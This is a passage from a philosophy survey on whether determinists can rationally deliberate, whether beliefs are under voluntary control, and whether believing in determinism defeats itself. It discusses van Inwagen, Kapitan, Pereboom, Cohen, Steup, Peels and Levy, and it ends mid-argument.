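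*On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* (Caruso, 2020) adopts Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active mental process aimed at working out which of several mutually incompatible things to do. The deliberator may weigh reasons, but need not. The aim of working out what to do distinguishes deliberating from predicting. *Sceptical Deliberations* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2020) points out that people answer "Shall I go?" by making a decision, but "Will I go?" by forming a belief. Rational deliberation also requires the deliberator's relevant beliefs to be consistent. For example, someone who knows that he cannot fly to Mars cannot rationally deliberate about whether to fly there.

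What a deliberator must believe differs from what must be true for deliberation to occur. A man who believes that both doors of a room are unlocked can deliberate about which to leave by, even if one is locked. Most of the literature concerns what deliberators must believe.

### The room with two doors

In 1983 van Inwagen described a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. He can deliberate about which handle to try first. It seems that he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, and Chevarie-Cossette finds only one participant in the debate who disagrees.

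Van Inwagen's explanation is that a deliberator must believe that each of her options is possible for her, a claim that E. J. Coffman and Ted Warfield later named the "belief-in-ability thesis". The man in the room cannot believe this about both doors. A determinist seems to be in the same position whenever she has a choice, because she thinks that the past and the laws of nature make only one of her options possible, and she does not know which. If the thesis is true, she holds a belief that contradicts her determinism whenever she deliberates. Van Inwagen concluded that people who reject free will condemn themselves to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

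The argument also needs the premise that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise. A compatibilist determinist thinks she is able to take either option, and Chevarie-Cossette observes that this belief can be rational even if compatibilism is false, since rational people have false beliefs. He therefore redirects the argument at the "leeway sceptic", who believes that she never has real alternatives. In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen keeps determinists as the target by stipulating that determinism does rule out the ability to do otherwise, and that a deliberator is rational only if she is not mistaken about this.

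Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that deliberating presupposes some belief in freedom. In *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, the philosopher Neil Levy reasons that it should therefore be possible to frame a minimal version of that belief that everyone could accept. Van Inwagen's thesis is the best-known candidate, and van Inwagen thought that all philosophers who had considered deliberation agreed on it. Levy argues that van Inwagen and his many followers are wrong.

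The thesis would be a doubtful basis for agreement in any case, because the two sides can disagree about what "possible" means, just as they do about "open". It also faces counterexamples that don't involve determinism. In Chevarie-Cossette's example, James is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. He has no belief about whether either street is blocked, and reasonably assumes for practical purposes that both are clear. Karen Nielsen's example is the climber Aron Ralston, whose hand was stuck under a boulder. Someone in that position may well doubt that he can cut off his own hand, but it would be irrational not to consider it.

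### Kapitan's hiker

Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, accepts that deliberators regard their options as open, but explains this without attributing any belief in indeterminism to them. He imagines a hiker who stops at a fork and answers a companion's questions. The hiker says that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses. He cannot yet tell which one he will take, and he is unaware of anything that will cause him to choose one or the other. Kapitan bases his analysis on these answers. A person presumes that an action is open to her if and only if she presumes two things:

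- *Efficacy.* She would perform the action if and only if she chose to.
- *Contingency.* If S is any set of her beliefs, then neither her performing the action nor her not performing it is a consequence of S.

Several actions form a range of open alternatives for an agent if she presumes that each is open and that she cannot perform them all. In Kapitan's usage, she can presume something without being able to put it into words.

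Efficacy alone is not enough for deliberation. Nadia, in an ice cream shop, believes that she would eat chocolate if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, knows that chocolate gives her a rash, and believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not open to her, and she doesn't deliberate about it.

Contingency depends on how a person sees her own beliefs, not on everything they imply. For example, at ten in the morning Mr Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three. By 2.44 he has forgotten, and he starts deliberating about playing golf at three. His beliefs imply that he will not play golf, but he overlooks this, so golf still seems open to him.

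A determinist can satisfy both presumptions. She can believe that whatever she will do is already determined without believing of any particular action that it is determined. In Kapitan's example, an astrologer tells Nadia that it is already determined that she will not choose a certain one of the remaining 32 flavours. She believes him but has no idea which flavour he means. An incompatibilist who accepts the belief-in-ability thesis has to say that Nadia cannot rationally deliberate about what to order. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because she is hungry, likes some flavours more than others, and will get a good one only by choosing. He thinks she can deliberate just as well if she believes that her choice of one particular flavour, whichever it is, is already determined.

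Nadia differs from the man in the room because nothing would stop her from getting any flavour she chose. The man satisfies contingency, since his beliefs imply neither that he will leave by the left door nor that he will not. He fails efficacy because he does not presume that he would leave by the left door if he chose to.

### Nelkin and Pereboom on making a difference

Dana Nelkin also explains the case by what the man believes his deliberation does. Her condition, as Cohen quotes it, is that rational deliberators must believe that they have multiple alternatives and that their deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among them. A customer deliberating over a lunch menu, for example, must believe that her deliberation will explain why she orders an appetizer rather than a salad. The man in the room cannot believe this about the doors, because the lock would explain why he left by one rather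 than the other. Cohen takes "alternatives" to mean actions a person thinks she might or might not perform. If Nelkin meant real abilities to do otherwise, determinists who are incompatibilists could not meet her condition.

Nelkin's overall view is less neutral than this condition, because she also holds that rational deliberators are committed to thinking of themselves as free in the sense of being accountable. Chevarie-Cossette notes that she considers this a problem for free will sceptics.

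Pereboom has two conditions, and neither mentions accountability. To deliberate rationally about several options, a person must satisfy both:

- *Epistemic openness.* For each option, she is not certain that she will take it and not certain that she won't. Her taking it is also consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or at least she does not believe that it is inconsistent with one.
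- *Deliberative efficacy.* For each option, she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge it best, then under normal conditions she would take it on the basis of that deliberation.

A proposition is settled for someone if she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it. The table compares van Inwagen's man with a determinist who faces two doors she believes are unlocked. She also believes that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise.

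| Condition | Man who believes one door is locked | Determinist who believes both are unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Believes that leaving by either door is possible, given the past and the laws | Not met | Not met |
| Epistemic openness | Met | Met |
| Deliberative efficacy | Not met | Met |

If the man cannot deliberate and the determinist can, only efficacy explains the difference. Epistemic openness therefore cannot fully account for rational deliberation, as deliberation-compatibilists now concede.

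An example of Levy's also favours efficacy over belief in ability. In *Determinist deliberations*, Levy (2006) argues that compatibilists must show both that a deliberating determinist is consistent and that her belief in determinism does not put her under great psychological strain. In his example, Sally knows that one of two doors is locked but not which one. She also knows that the unlocked door is the one a perfectly accurate predictor has predicted she will choose. Levy thinks that Sally can deliberate, because she knows that the door she goes through depends on the result of her deliberation. If he is right, believing that one door is locked does not by itself prevent deliberation. It prevents van Inwagen's man from deliberating because which door is locked has nothing to do with what he will decide.

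In *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, Pećnjak and Anić (2026) object that Sally has no reason to deliberate, because she can grab either handle without thinking and the door will open. That is true if she only wants to get out. But if one door leads to the garden and the other to the street, she has the usual reason to think about where she would rather be.

Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, considers Pereboom's defence the most sophisticated so far but concludes that it fails. He argues that Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a situation in which deliberating would be irrational and one in which deliberation-compatibilists think it appropriate. The contrast between the table's two columns was supposed to explain this difference. Cohen challenges it with a deliberator who, he argues, meets all the compatibilist conditions and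 still cannot rationally deliberate.

### Betty and the two buttons

Cohen's Betty believes she has a choice between two buttons. The left button would give her $1,000, which she wants because she is in debt. The right would give the money to Oxfam, which would help people far worse off. She also believes a team of neuroscientists has tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will briefly strengthen or weaken her egoism. If they strengthen it, she will decide on the left button and press it; if they weaken it, she will decide on the right button and press that. They will not alter her judgement about which button she has most reason to press, but she will press the one they picked whatever she judges. She does not know which one they picked.

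Cohen argues that Betty meets the conditions of Kapitan, Nelkin and Pereboom without inconsistency. Nothing she believes rules out pressing either button, and she believes she would press whichever one she decided on. She also believes that under normal conditions she would act on her judgement. Her conditions are not normal, but people can rationally deliberate while suspecting that they will not do what they judge best. A man at a tiresome children's party can deliberate about helping a friend move furniture that evening, even though he suspects he will feel too selfish to go by then.

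Cohen argues that Betty still cannot rationally deliberate, relying on a principle he calls "Causal Influence". Suppose a person believes that someone else will do one of two things, and that she cannot causally contribute to either. If she also believes that one of them, together with the laws of nature, is sufficient for an event, and that the other is sufficient for the event not to happen, then according to the principle she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. Cohen supports the principle with the example of Alex, who is watching billiards on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the 14 ball will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, the 7 ball will. Alex cannot deliberate about which ball to let in. Cohen thinks Betty can no more influence the neuroscientists than Alex can influence the player.

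Cohen then constructs three more cases, in which Betty believes about herself what is true of Plum in Pereboom's Cases 2 to 4. In Case 2 she attributes her coming decision to programming at the beginning of her life, in Case 3 to her community's training, and in Case 4 only to ordinary determinism. Cohen sees no relevant difference between one case and the next, so he concludes that she cannot rationally deliberate in any of them. He thinks the best explanation is that in every case she believes that factors beyond her control will determine what she does. He proposes that a rational deliberator must not believe that she isn't the source of her action, in a sense of "source" that determinism excludes. Since he thinks that responsibility requires being a source in the same sense, he expects his argument and Pereboom's to succeed or fail together.

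That would be awkward for Caruso, who accepts Pereboom's argument about Plum but thinks that determinists can deliberate. He begins his defence by saying that one morning he deliberated rationally about what to wear while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. He considers this more certain than any philosophical argument against it. Deliberation-incompatibilists will grant that he deliberated but deny that he did so rationally, so he also needs a reply to the four cases.

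Caruso gives the hard-line reply that Betty can rationally deliberate in all four cases. Alex contributes nothing to the shot, but Betty's own decision will be among the causes of her pressing a button. Caruso thinks the only influence that matters for deliberation is that the causal chain passes through the person's "agential structures" and the action results from her decision. Betty has no reason to believe she lacks this influence. Blame in the basic desert sense requires her to be the source of her action in a stronger sense, which determinism rules out. A sceptic can therefore accept the argument about Plum and reject the one about Betty.

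Cohen anticipates that opponents will exempt a person's own decisions from Causal Influence. He finds the exemption ad hoc, though he does not expect them to agree. Deliberation aims at a decision, which is a good reason to treat one's own decisions differently from a stranger's billiard shot.

Caruso's verdict on Case 1 is harder to accept. Betty believes that her decision will cause her to press a button, but also that she will press the same one whatever she judges best. Comparing her debts with the needs of Oxfam's beneficiaries then seems as futile as choosing a door that may be locked. Caruso grants that she meets the efficacy condition, but she meets it only because it includes the words "under normal conditions". If Betty can set aside the neuroscientists as abnormal, the man in the room can presumably set aside the lock, and the condition no longer explains why he cannot deliberate.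 Pereboom suggests a weaker version, which Cohen also considers, that requires a deliberator to believe only that she *might* act on her judgement under the actual conditions. The man seems to meet that version too, since for all he knows the door he judges best is the unlocked one.

A deliberation-compatibilist would do better to deny that Betty meets the efficacy condition in Case 1. Nelkin considered a similar case and agreed that someone who learns of such manipulation cannot rationally deliberate. Cohen asks why a coin toss should stop Betty's deliberation from explaining her action if other determining causes do not. One answer is that the neuroscientists' influence in Case 1 settles which button she presses regardless of her judgement, whereas an ordinary determinist can believe that earlier causes will produce her action partly by producing her judgement. This reply saves Case 4 for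 the compatibilist, but Pereboom would still need to word the condition so that it allows for weakness of will but still excludes locked doors.

### Deciding to do what may be impossible

Chevarie-Cossette raises an objection that does not involve manipulators. He argues that a person who deliberates rationally must be able to decide rationally on one of her options. But it is irrational for her to decide to do something she believes she cannot do, as in "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot". Decisions help people plan, and they cannot plan around an action they believe is impossible. He thinks it is almost as bad to decide on one of two options while believing that one is impossible and not knowing which.

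Leeway sceptics think that people can do only what they actually do. Suppose Skye, a leeway sceptic, is deliberating about whether to run or swim. She believes that one of these is impossible for her. Once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she is able to. Until then, she has decided to do something that, for all she knows, is impossible. The problem lasts longer when she doubts her resolve. If she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she won't go, then for that week she also suspects that she cannot carry out her decision.

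Skye could answer that her decision is a good basis for planning because she *would* run if she decided to. Chevarie-Cossette replies that she is then using "can" in a conditional sense, and that people can often do otherwise in that sense, so leeway scepticism is false. He thinks it is ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for responsibility. But a sceptic can justify the distinction, because Skye only needs to know what would result from her decisions in order to plan, while other people would need to know that she was able to decide differently, given the same past and laws of nature, in order to blame her in the basic desert sense. Chevarie-Cossette is sympathetic to leeway scepticism, and expects this argument to convince fewer people than his account of deliberation.

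James can deliberate about the two streets without believing that either is clear, so Chevarie-Cossette usefully corrects everyone's conditions by specifying what a rational deliberator must not believe instead of what she must believe. The deliberator must *not* believe that, under normal circumstances, she would fail to do what she decided to do. Compatibilists and incompatibilists can both accept this as a necessary condition, although the problem with "normal" remains. They still disagree about whether she must also not believe that she lacks real alternatives. A minimal claim of the kind Levy hoped for therefore seems possible, but it concerns the effects of deciding, not freedom.

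### Whether anyone deliberates in a deterministic world

A person could satisfy every condition on her beliefs and, according to some incompatibilists, still not deliberate. Pećnjak and Anić set aside whether determinists are consistent and ask what would be left of deliberation if determinism were true. They define deliberation as an extended mental process of weighing mutually incompatible alternatives and eventually choosing one through the agent's own extra effort. They take the idea of extra effort from Edmund Henden, who describes a deliberator whose reasons do not decisively favour either option and who must settle the matter by an act of her own. Their argument has four steps:

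1. If determinism is true, the initial state of the world and the laws of nature determine every mental process.
2. Deliberation is active. It is something a person undertakes and controls, not something she undergoes.
3. Nobody initiates or controls a process that follows uniquely from the initial state and the laws.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody deliberates.

Pećnjak and Anić argue that people in a deterministic world would have only the illusion of deliberating. They use Velleman's metaphor to describe such a person as merely an arena in which thoughts occur. They add that a determinist in a libertarian world can deliberate despite her mistaken belief, because on their view whether she deliberates depends on what her world is like and not on what she believes about it.

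Compatibilists will reject step 3. Pećnjak and Anić support it by arguing that the initial state and the laws fully explain a person's thinking and so make any control of her own redundant. This resembles bypassing, and the same reply applies. In a deterministic world, a woman's weighing of her reasons can still cause her decision, just as worn brakes can still cause a car crash. Step 3 needs support from something like the consequence argument or the argument about Plum. Even those arguments may not be enough, because Pereboom denies that determined people have the control that desert requires but still believes they deliberate.

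On Pećnjak and Anić's definition, a psychologist who watched a woman compare two flats for an hour would need to know whether determinism is true to say whether the woman had deliberated. Pereboom's definition also calls deliberation an active process, so it is neutral only if "active" has a meaning that both sides can accept. One proposal is that the process is active if the woman's aim of deciding where to live guides her thinking and she would think differently if she noticed different reasons. A psychologist could find evidence of both without taking a view on determinism. Pećnjak and Anić would answer that, in a deterministic world, her aim and her responses to reasons are just more events that happen in her.

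## Forming a belief on the evidence

A woman who spends an hour comparing two flats seems to be doing something, but believing often looks more passive. Ruth glances out of her kitchen window, sees rain and believes that it is raining. She does not weigh anything up or decide what to think, and with the rain in front of her she cannot help believing it.

"Doxastic" means "relating to belief". Doxastic voluntarists hold that at least some beliefs are under voluntary control, and doxastic involuntarists hold that none are. Most philosophers now favour involuntarism, which seems to mean that Ruth's belief is something that happens to her.

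### Believing at will

*Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* (Odoj, 2025) sets out the best-known arguments for involuntarism, which come from Bernard Williams and William Alston. Williams argued that the nature of belief rules out believing at will. If Ruth could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and she would know this. She could then hardly regard it as a belief, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are. Critics have questioned whether she would have to know that she could acquire beliefs this way. Barbara Winters proposed a more careful version, which holds that nobody can think both that she has a certain belief and that its origin and persistence have no connection with its truth.

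Alston's argument was psychological. He asked readers whether they could simply decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, even if offered $500 million. If Ruth got the same offer for believing that it is dry outside, she could say that it is dry and go out without a coat, but she would still believe that it is raining.

Cases of mixed evidence are less clear. Carl Ginet describes a driver who, fifty miles from home, wonders whether the door is locked and decides to believe that it is because going back would be a nuisance. *In defense of doxastic blame* (Rettler, 2017) explains Alston's answer to such cases, which is that either the way the evidence seems to the person directly causes the belief, or he only acts as if the claim were true without believing it. *The Influence View on Responsible Belief* (Peels, 2018) allows a few real cases of believing at will. A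 stranded climber may be able to believe at will that he will survive if believing it improves his chances, but Ruth's case is different because her beliefs don't affect the weather.

Alston agreed that people have other kinds of control over their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) lists four kinds that he distinguished:

- *Basic control.* Ruth can imagine a pink elephant just like that.
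- *Non-basic immediate control.* She can turn on a light, provided the electricity is working. In the same way, she can find out whether it is raining by opening the curtains.
- *Long-range control.* She can learn an instrument over several years, and can sometimes change a belief over months by choosing what to read and whom to spend time with.
- *Indirect influence.* She may visit relatives with different politics and find that her own opinions change, without having aimed at any particular belief.

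Many authors take voluntarism to be about basic control, which Ruth lacks over her belief about the rain. Whether anyone has such control can be a question that is neutral about free will. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* defines doing something at will as deciding to do it and then doing it as a direct result of that intention, and reserves "direct voluntary control" for cases in which the person also had control over whether she decided. Without taking a view on free will, a psychologist could therefore establish that Ruth cannot believe at will.

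### Steup's conditional

The epistemologist Matthias Steup thinks involuntarists use too narrow a notion of control. Steup (2012) argues in *Belief control and intentionality* that rejecting voluntarism is less straightforward than its opponents suppose. Compatibilists accept that Ruth can take her umbrella freely even if her reasons determine that she will. Her evidence determines her belief in much the same way, so Steup sees no good ground for calling the act free and the belief unfree. Li (2026) reports in *Belief, Agency, and the Spontaneity of Consciousness* that Steup calls this preference for practical reasons "chauvinism". Steup concludes that if a compatibilist notion of control is right for action, then most belief is voluntary too.

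Descartes treated assent as an act of will. Hobbes objected that people believe what valid arguments prove whether they want to or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Descartes seems to have been a compatibilist about free will, which would explain how he could think all assent is voluntary without thinking that people can believe whatever they wish.

In 2008 Steup proposed that a belief is free if it is "weakly intentional" and results from a reasons-responsive mental process. A weakly intentional belief is no accident, and the person who holds it has a favourable attitude towards it. She need not first form an intention to believe, just as people intentionally unscrew a toothpaste cap without forming an intention to do so. Ruth's belief is free on this account because she is comfortable with it and would give it up if she noticed that the water was coming from a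 neighbour's hose. Steup contrasts such beliefs with those of Albert, a compulsive hand-washer who believes that his hands are covered in dangerous germs however good his evidence that they are clean.

Schmitt (2015), in *Freedom and (theoretical) Reason*, finds two versions of Steup's conditional:

- *General.* If compatibilism is true, then doxastic voluntarism is true.
- *Reasons-responsive.* If reasons-responsive compatibilism is true, then doxastic voluntarism is true.

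Schmitt argues that Steup's arguments for both versions fail, which leaves us with no reason to accept either. The general version looks especially vulnerable because compatibilists have different accounts of control. Ruth does not meet the traditional condition that she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. If she had chosen to believe that it was dry, she would still have believed that it was raining. A traditional compatibilist can therefore agree with Alston.

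Schmitt also argues against the reasons-responsive version by appealing to the impossibility of epistemic akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, as when a smoker lights a cigarette while thinking she shouldn't. Epistemic akrasia would be believing something against one's judgement of the evidence. One way to develop the objection is to point out that people who act voluntarily can recognize a sufficient reason and ignore it. If Ruth cannot do this with her evidence of rain, her believing differs importantly from voluntary action.

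Steup could reply in two ways. He could question whether epistemic akrasia is impossible, since Levy (2018), in *Believing in Compatibilism*, suspects only that it is extremely rare. He could also say that someone who always did what she judged best would have no less control over her actions than the smoker. The second reply seems right about control, but it does not show that a belief is voluntary in the sense Alston denied.

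Booth, in *On some recent moves in defense of doxastic compatibilism*, argues that this gap leaves philosophers like Steup with a dilemma. If they say that beliefs are intentional, they must explain why it so strongly seems to many people that beliefs are not. If they say that a belief can be free without being voluntary, they must explain why their conditions are conditions of *freedom*. Booth had already argued, in *Compatibilism and free belief*, that Steup's analogy with action is incompatible with his denial that believing at will requires an intention that can cause the belief.

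Conor McHugh accepts that beliefs are not voluntary and compares them with intentions rather than actions. He thinks an intention or a belief is free if the person can recognize and react to reasons for and against it. In his view, voluntary control over beliefs would even make people less free. For example, if Ruth could choose to believe that it was dry in exchange for money, she would go on to plan a picnic despite having excellent reasons not to.

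### Two meanings of "doxastic compatibilism"

Philosophers call both Steup and McHugh doxastic compatibilists, although Steup thinks that belief is voluntary and McHugh thinks that it is not. The label has two meanings. One is that freedom of belief is compatible with determinism. Bayer (2009) uses this meaning in *The elusiveness of doxastic compatibilism*, and argues that many epistemologists who take determinism seriously need some such view. The other, common in work on the ethics of belief, is that people can have obligations about their beliefs, or be responsible for them, without voluntary control over them.

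Peels uses the label in the latter way and cites papers by Bayer and Steup as examples. But Bayer introduces the label in connection with determinism, and Steup does not think beliefs are involuntary.

The two views are independent. Someone could hold that Ruth is responsible for beliefs she cannot choose, and also that this responsibility requires determinism to be false. Steup holds that free belief must be voluntary, and that it can be voluntary even if determinism is true. Peels added to the confusion in his book *Responsible Belief* by defining compatibilism about free will in terms of the inability to act otherwise. Levy objected that compatibilists disagree among themselves about whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, as do incompatibilists. Peels conceded that he should have defined compatibilism in terms of determinism.

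### Whether evidence forces belief

Peels and Levy also disagree about what control is. In *Against Doxastic Compatibilism* (2014), Peels grants that people have reasons-responsive control over their beliefs but denies that this control is enough to make them responsible for those beliefs. He thinks examples meant to show otherwise are plausible only because the people in them can influence what they believe. On his "Influence View", people are responsible for their beliefs because of voluntary actions that affect those beliefs, such as gathering evidence or becoming more open-minded. A prime minister who wrongly believes there was no fraud may be to blame because she could have ordered an investigation.

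Peels holds that evidence usually forces beliefs on people, meaning that nothing a person wills at the time can affect whether she has the belief. Ruth, for example, may hope for a dry afternoon but still believe that it is raining.

To show that responding to evidence is not enough for responsibility, Peels imagines creatures who form roughly the same beliefs as we do from the same experiences, but cannot influence what they believe. They cannot look for evidence, improve their habits of thought, or even decide to think about their reasons. Peels thinks we would not hold them responsible, because neither their evidence nor the way they process it is up to them.

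Levy denies that anyone is responsible for anything, so his reply concerns only agency and control. He holds that a person controls an action or a belief to the extent that the process causing it is sensitive to reasons. She has more control if she can respond to a broader range of reasons and to smaller differences in their strength. A novice driver has some control of a car, but a professional notices more reasons to adjust her speed and adjusts it more finely. Similarly, Ruth has more control over her beliefs about the weather than a child who thinks it is raining whenever the window is wet.

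Levy argues that when Ruth's mechanisms respond to the evidence, Ruth herself is responding, because those mechanisms are part of what she is. Peels wants to add intentions, but an intention that responds to reasons would add more of the same kind of control, and one that did not would only add randomness. Levy also does not accept that the evidence forces Ruth to believe, since if she had a power to resist the evidence, she could only use it for no reason.

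This account of control passes the test of neutrality because it neither requires indeterminism nor commits those who accept it to compatibilism. An incompatibilist can agree that Ruth controls her belief in Levy's sense and deny only that such control is enough for free will or moral responsibility.

Peels replied that his creatures have a kind of control, though not enough for responsibility. Levy's claim was about control, not responsibility, so the two agree on more than it first appears. But Peels objects that robots are partly made up of their mechanisms without being agents, and that people are partly made up of their digestive systems. The comparison with digestion is weak because digestion does not respond to reasons. A robot that responded to reasons would be a harder case for Levy.

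Peels admits that his use of "force" is partly stipulative. In his sense, the evidence forces Ruth to believe that it is raining, since wanting a dry day makes no difference to her belief. She need not be passive, though, because a belief can depend on her judgement even if it doesn't depend on what she wants.

Levy's other objection is that the Influence View only moves the problem to an earlier time. Suppose Chen's parents brought her up to be narrow-minded. She comes to believe that this is a vice, and works to become open-minded. If the evidence forced that belief on her, and the belief helped cause her efforts, it is hard to see how she could be responsible for them. Peels answers that it was still up to Chen whether to act on her belief, since she could have been too weak-willed to try. He adds that beliefs very often do not cause what people do. Libertarians can readily say this, but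 most compatibilists would want to explain Chen's freedom while accepting that her beliefs helped cause her efforts. Peels's account of responsible belief therefore depends on a disputed account of free action.

Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs*, doubt that the Influence View is about responsibility for *belief*. Suppose the prime minister would have stumbled on proof of the fraud if she had ordered orange juice instead of coffee that morning. She could have changed her belief by ordering juice, but it does not follow that she should have known about the fraud. Kalis and Schaubroeck think responsibility depends on how people respond to evidence. Holocaust deniers, for example, are to blame mainly for not accepting the evidence presented to them. White (2019), in *Against Voluntarism about Doxastic Responsibility*, also ties responsibility to how a person's reason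 influences her beliefs, and argues that this better explains when ignorance excuses wrongdoing.

Holocaust deniers are a problem for anyone who equates control with responding to evidence. If no evidence would change their minds, they seem to be in the same position as Albert, and so not to be blameworthy. Kalis and Schaubroeck could answer that deniers have a general capacity to respond to reasons but fail to use it about the Holocaust. Rettler agrees that blameworthy believers must be sensitive to reasons and appreciate them, but thinks they must also be able to carry out an intention to reflect, in a way that improves their beliefs.

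### A Frankfurt story about belief

In *Does doxastic responsibility entail the ability to believe otherwise*, Peels (2013) argues that it does. Frankfurt meant his story about Jones to refute the corresponding principle about action, so a similar story about belief would help Peels's opponents. Bayer tried to improve Steup's account by borrowing Fischer and Ravizza's moderate reasons-responsiveness, but found counterexamples even to the improved version. Bayer also concluded that convincing Frankfurt-style examples are much harder to find for belief than for action.

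Ruth's case suggests why. Suppose Black wants her to believe that it is raining, and will interfere with her brain if she is about to conclude anything else. She sees the rain and forms the belief without his help. Jones would have had an alternative if Black had been absent, but Ruth, with the rain in plain view, would have had none even then, so adding Black changes nothing. It is also unclear whether she deserves any credit for her belief.

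A juror with conflicting evidence is a better example, since we may blame her for concluding too hastily that the defendant is guilty. But Peels could say that we blame her for not considering the testimony carefully, which Black left up to her. This reply may not satisfy everyone. The review of *Responsible Belief* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds Peels's treatment of Frankfurt's scenarios unconvincing.

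Bayer ends by proposing a libertarian account of doxastic freedom. Odoj also defends a freedom that includes alternatives. She bases it on people's ability to deceive themselves and to monitor and control their own thinking. If Ruth has planned a picnic, she might persuade herself that the rain will soon stop, but she would find it much harder to persuade herself that no rain is falling. Alternatives of this kind therefore seem rarest in ordinary perception.

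### Agency without the will

Li sorts current views of belief by three claims that are each attractive but seem inconsistent:

- People cannot believe at will.
- Agency is the same in belief as in everyday action.
- Believing is itself an exercise of agency, and not merely the result of earlier acts.

Voluntarists such as Steup hold that people can believe at will. Galen Strawson denies that believing is an exercise of agency. He thinks that people act in thought only by setting up the conditions for it, and then wait to see what comes to mind. On this view, Ruth acts when she looks out of the window, and the belief then happens to her.

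Richard Moran, Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Boyle hold that belief involves its own form of agency. Ruth cannot believe at will that it is dry, and Moran thinks this reflects her responsiveness to reasons, which is a way of being active. Hieronymi describes a parent who wants to believe that her child is safe and makes a phone call to get evidence. By calling, the parent exercises "manipulative" control over her belief, like the control she has in moving an object. She exercises "evaluative" control when she takes the answer to show that the child is safe.

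Li considers an objection from Campbell and Greenberg that responsiveness to reasons could explain why people are responsible for their beliefs without being a kind of agency. Li tries to answer it with Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of spontaneity, a self-determination towards certain ends that comes before reflection and is more basic than the will. If believing is spontaneous in this sense, all three claims can be true. But incompatibilists may deny that self-determination is possible in a deterministic world, so the term needs further explanation before both sides can use it.

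Kearl (2023), in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, models inference on the causal theory of action. In that theory, an intention starts and sustains an intentional action, and Kearl thinks a conditional belief does the same for an inference. In one example, Tia draws 99 balls from an urn of 100 and sees that all are black. Guided by her belief that the last ball is black if the first 99 were, she becomes confident that it is black. Ham draws the same balls, but he becomes confident only because a hammer hits his head at just the right angle. Only Tia exercises what Kearl calls "belief-level control".

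Kearl's account would cover Ruth if she heard drumming on the roof and inferred that it was raining. It may not cover her if she simply sees the rain, since she might not infer anything. The account also needs an explanation of what it is for a belief to be caused in the right way, just as the causal theory of action needs one for actions.

The table applies four concepts of control to Ruth, Peels's creatures and Ham.

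| What control over a belief requires | Ruth sees rain | One of Peels's creatures sees rain | The hammer hits Ham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an intention to have the belief | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Sensitivity to reasons, as Levy describes it | Active | Active | Passive |
| Responding to reasons understood as reasons, as Kalis and Schaubroeck require | Active, if she can treat what she sees as a reason | Passive | Passive |
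| Being able to believe otherwise, given the same past and laws | Passive, if the evidence determined her belief | Passive, if the evidence determined its belief | Passive, if the blow determined his confidence |

Kalis and Schaubroeck disagree with Levy because they compare the creatures to thermostats, which react differently to different temperatures without taking anything as a reason. Peels says only that the creatures cannot decide to reflect, so Levy could reply that they might still understand their reasons.

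If we define control as requiring an intention to believe, Ruth is no more active than Ham. That is a serious drawback for a psychologist who wants to distinguish between learning something and suffering a blow to the head. The two cases differ in sensitivity to reasons, which a psychologist can test by changing the evidence and seeing whether the belief changes.

The answer depends on determinism only under the requirement in the table's last row. Libertarians need not impose that requirement on every belief. If Ruth could have believed otherwise while seeing exactly the same rain, the extra freedom would only have allowed her to be wrong about the weather. Libertarians can instead say that she was free to look out of the window or not, and to look again if she had doubts.

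## Reasoning to the conclusion that determinism is true

On Levy's account, Ruth controls her belief about the rain even if her evidence determines it. According to a very old objection to determinism, nobody could hold a determined belief for good reasons. Suppose Nora argues that determinism is true because David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct and implies that the world is deterministic. Her friend Leo answers that if she is right, the distant past and the laws of nature made her say so, and she has not been reasoning at all.

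If Leo is correct, nobody in a deterministic world infers anything. Any definition of inference would then have to require that the thinker could have concluded otherwise, given the same past and laws, so no definition could be neutral.

### Three conclusions

The objection goes back to Epicurus. In a fragment that opens Robert Lockie's *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, Epicurus says that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity can hardly find fault with a person who denies it, because the theory implies that the denial happens by necessity too. Elzein and Pernu (2019) remark in *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?* that Epicurus does not make clear why necessity should make an argument any worse.

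Later philosophers have offered explanations, which they use to support three conclusions that are easy to confuse:

- Determinism is false.
- Nobody can justifiably believe that determinism is true.
- Nobody can consistently urge determinism on other people.

*Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?* (Chevarie-Cossette, 2019) distinguishes propositions that refute themselves from beliefs that defeat themselves. "No universal proposition is true" refutes itself because it is a universal proposition. Determinism contains no such contradiction, but a belief can defeat itself without one. If a student believes that he has no beliefs, holding that belief makes it false. If he comes to believe that he will not acquire a single justified belief today, he may be right, but then he is not justified in believing it.

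At worst, Nora's belief is like Tommy's belief about justification: either false or unjustified. To show that it is false, Leo needs a further premise, such as that people are justified in believing at least some things.

### Causes and reasons

Lucas (1970), in *The freedom of the will*, compares the determinist with a Marxist who says that all ideologies merely reflect the class interests of the people who hold them. The Marxist's own views must then do so too, and have no better claim to be true than anyone else's. Similarly, if the determinist is right, he says so only because of his heredity and environment. Pratt, in *Why Is Physicalism Self-Refuting?*, reproduces a longer passage in which Lucas adds that the determinist's arguments would be mere conditioned reflexes and concludes that determinism cannot be true.

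Applied to Nora, the argument runs as follows:

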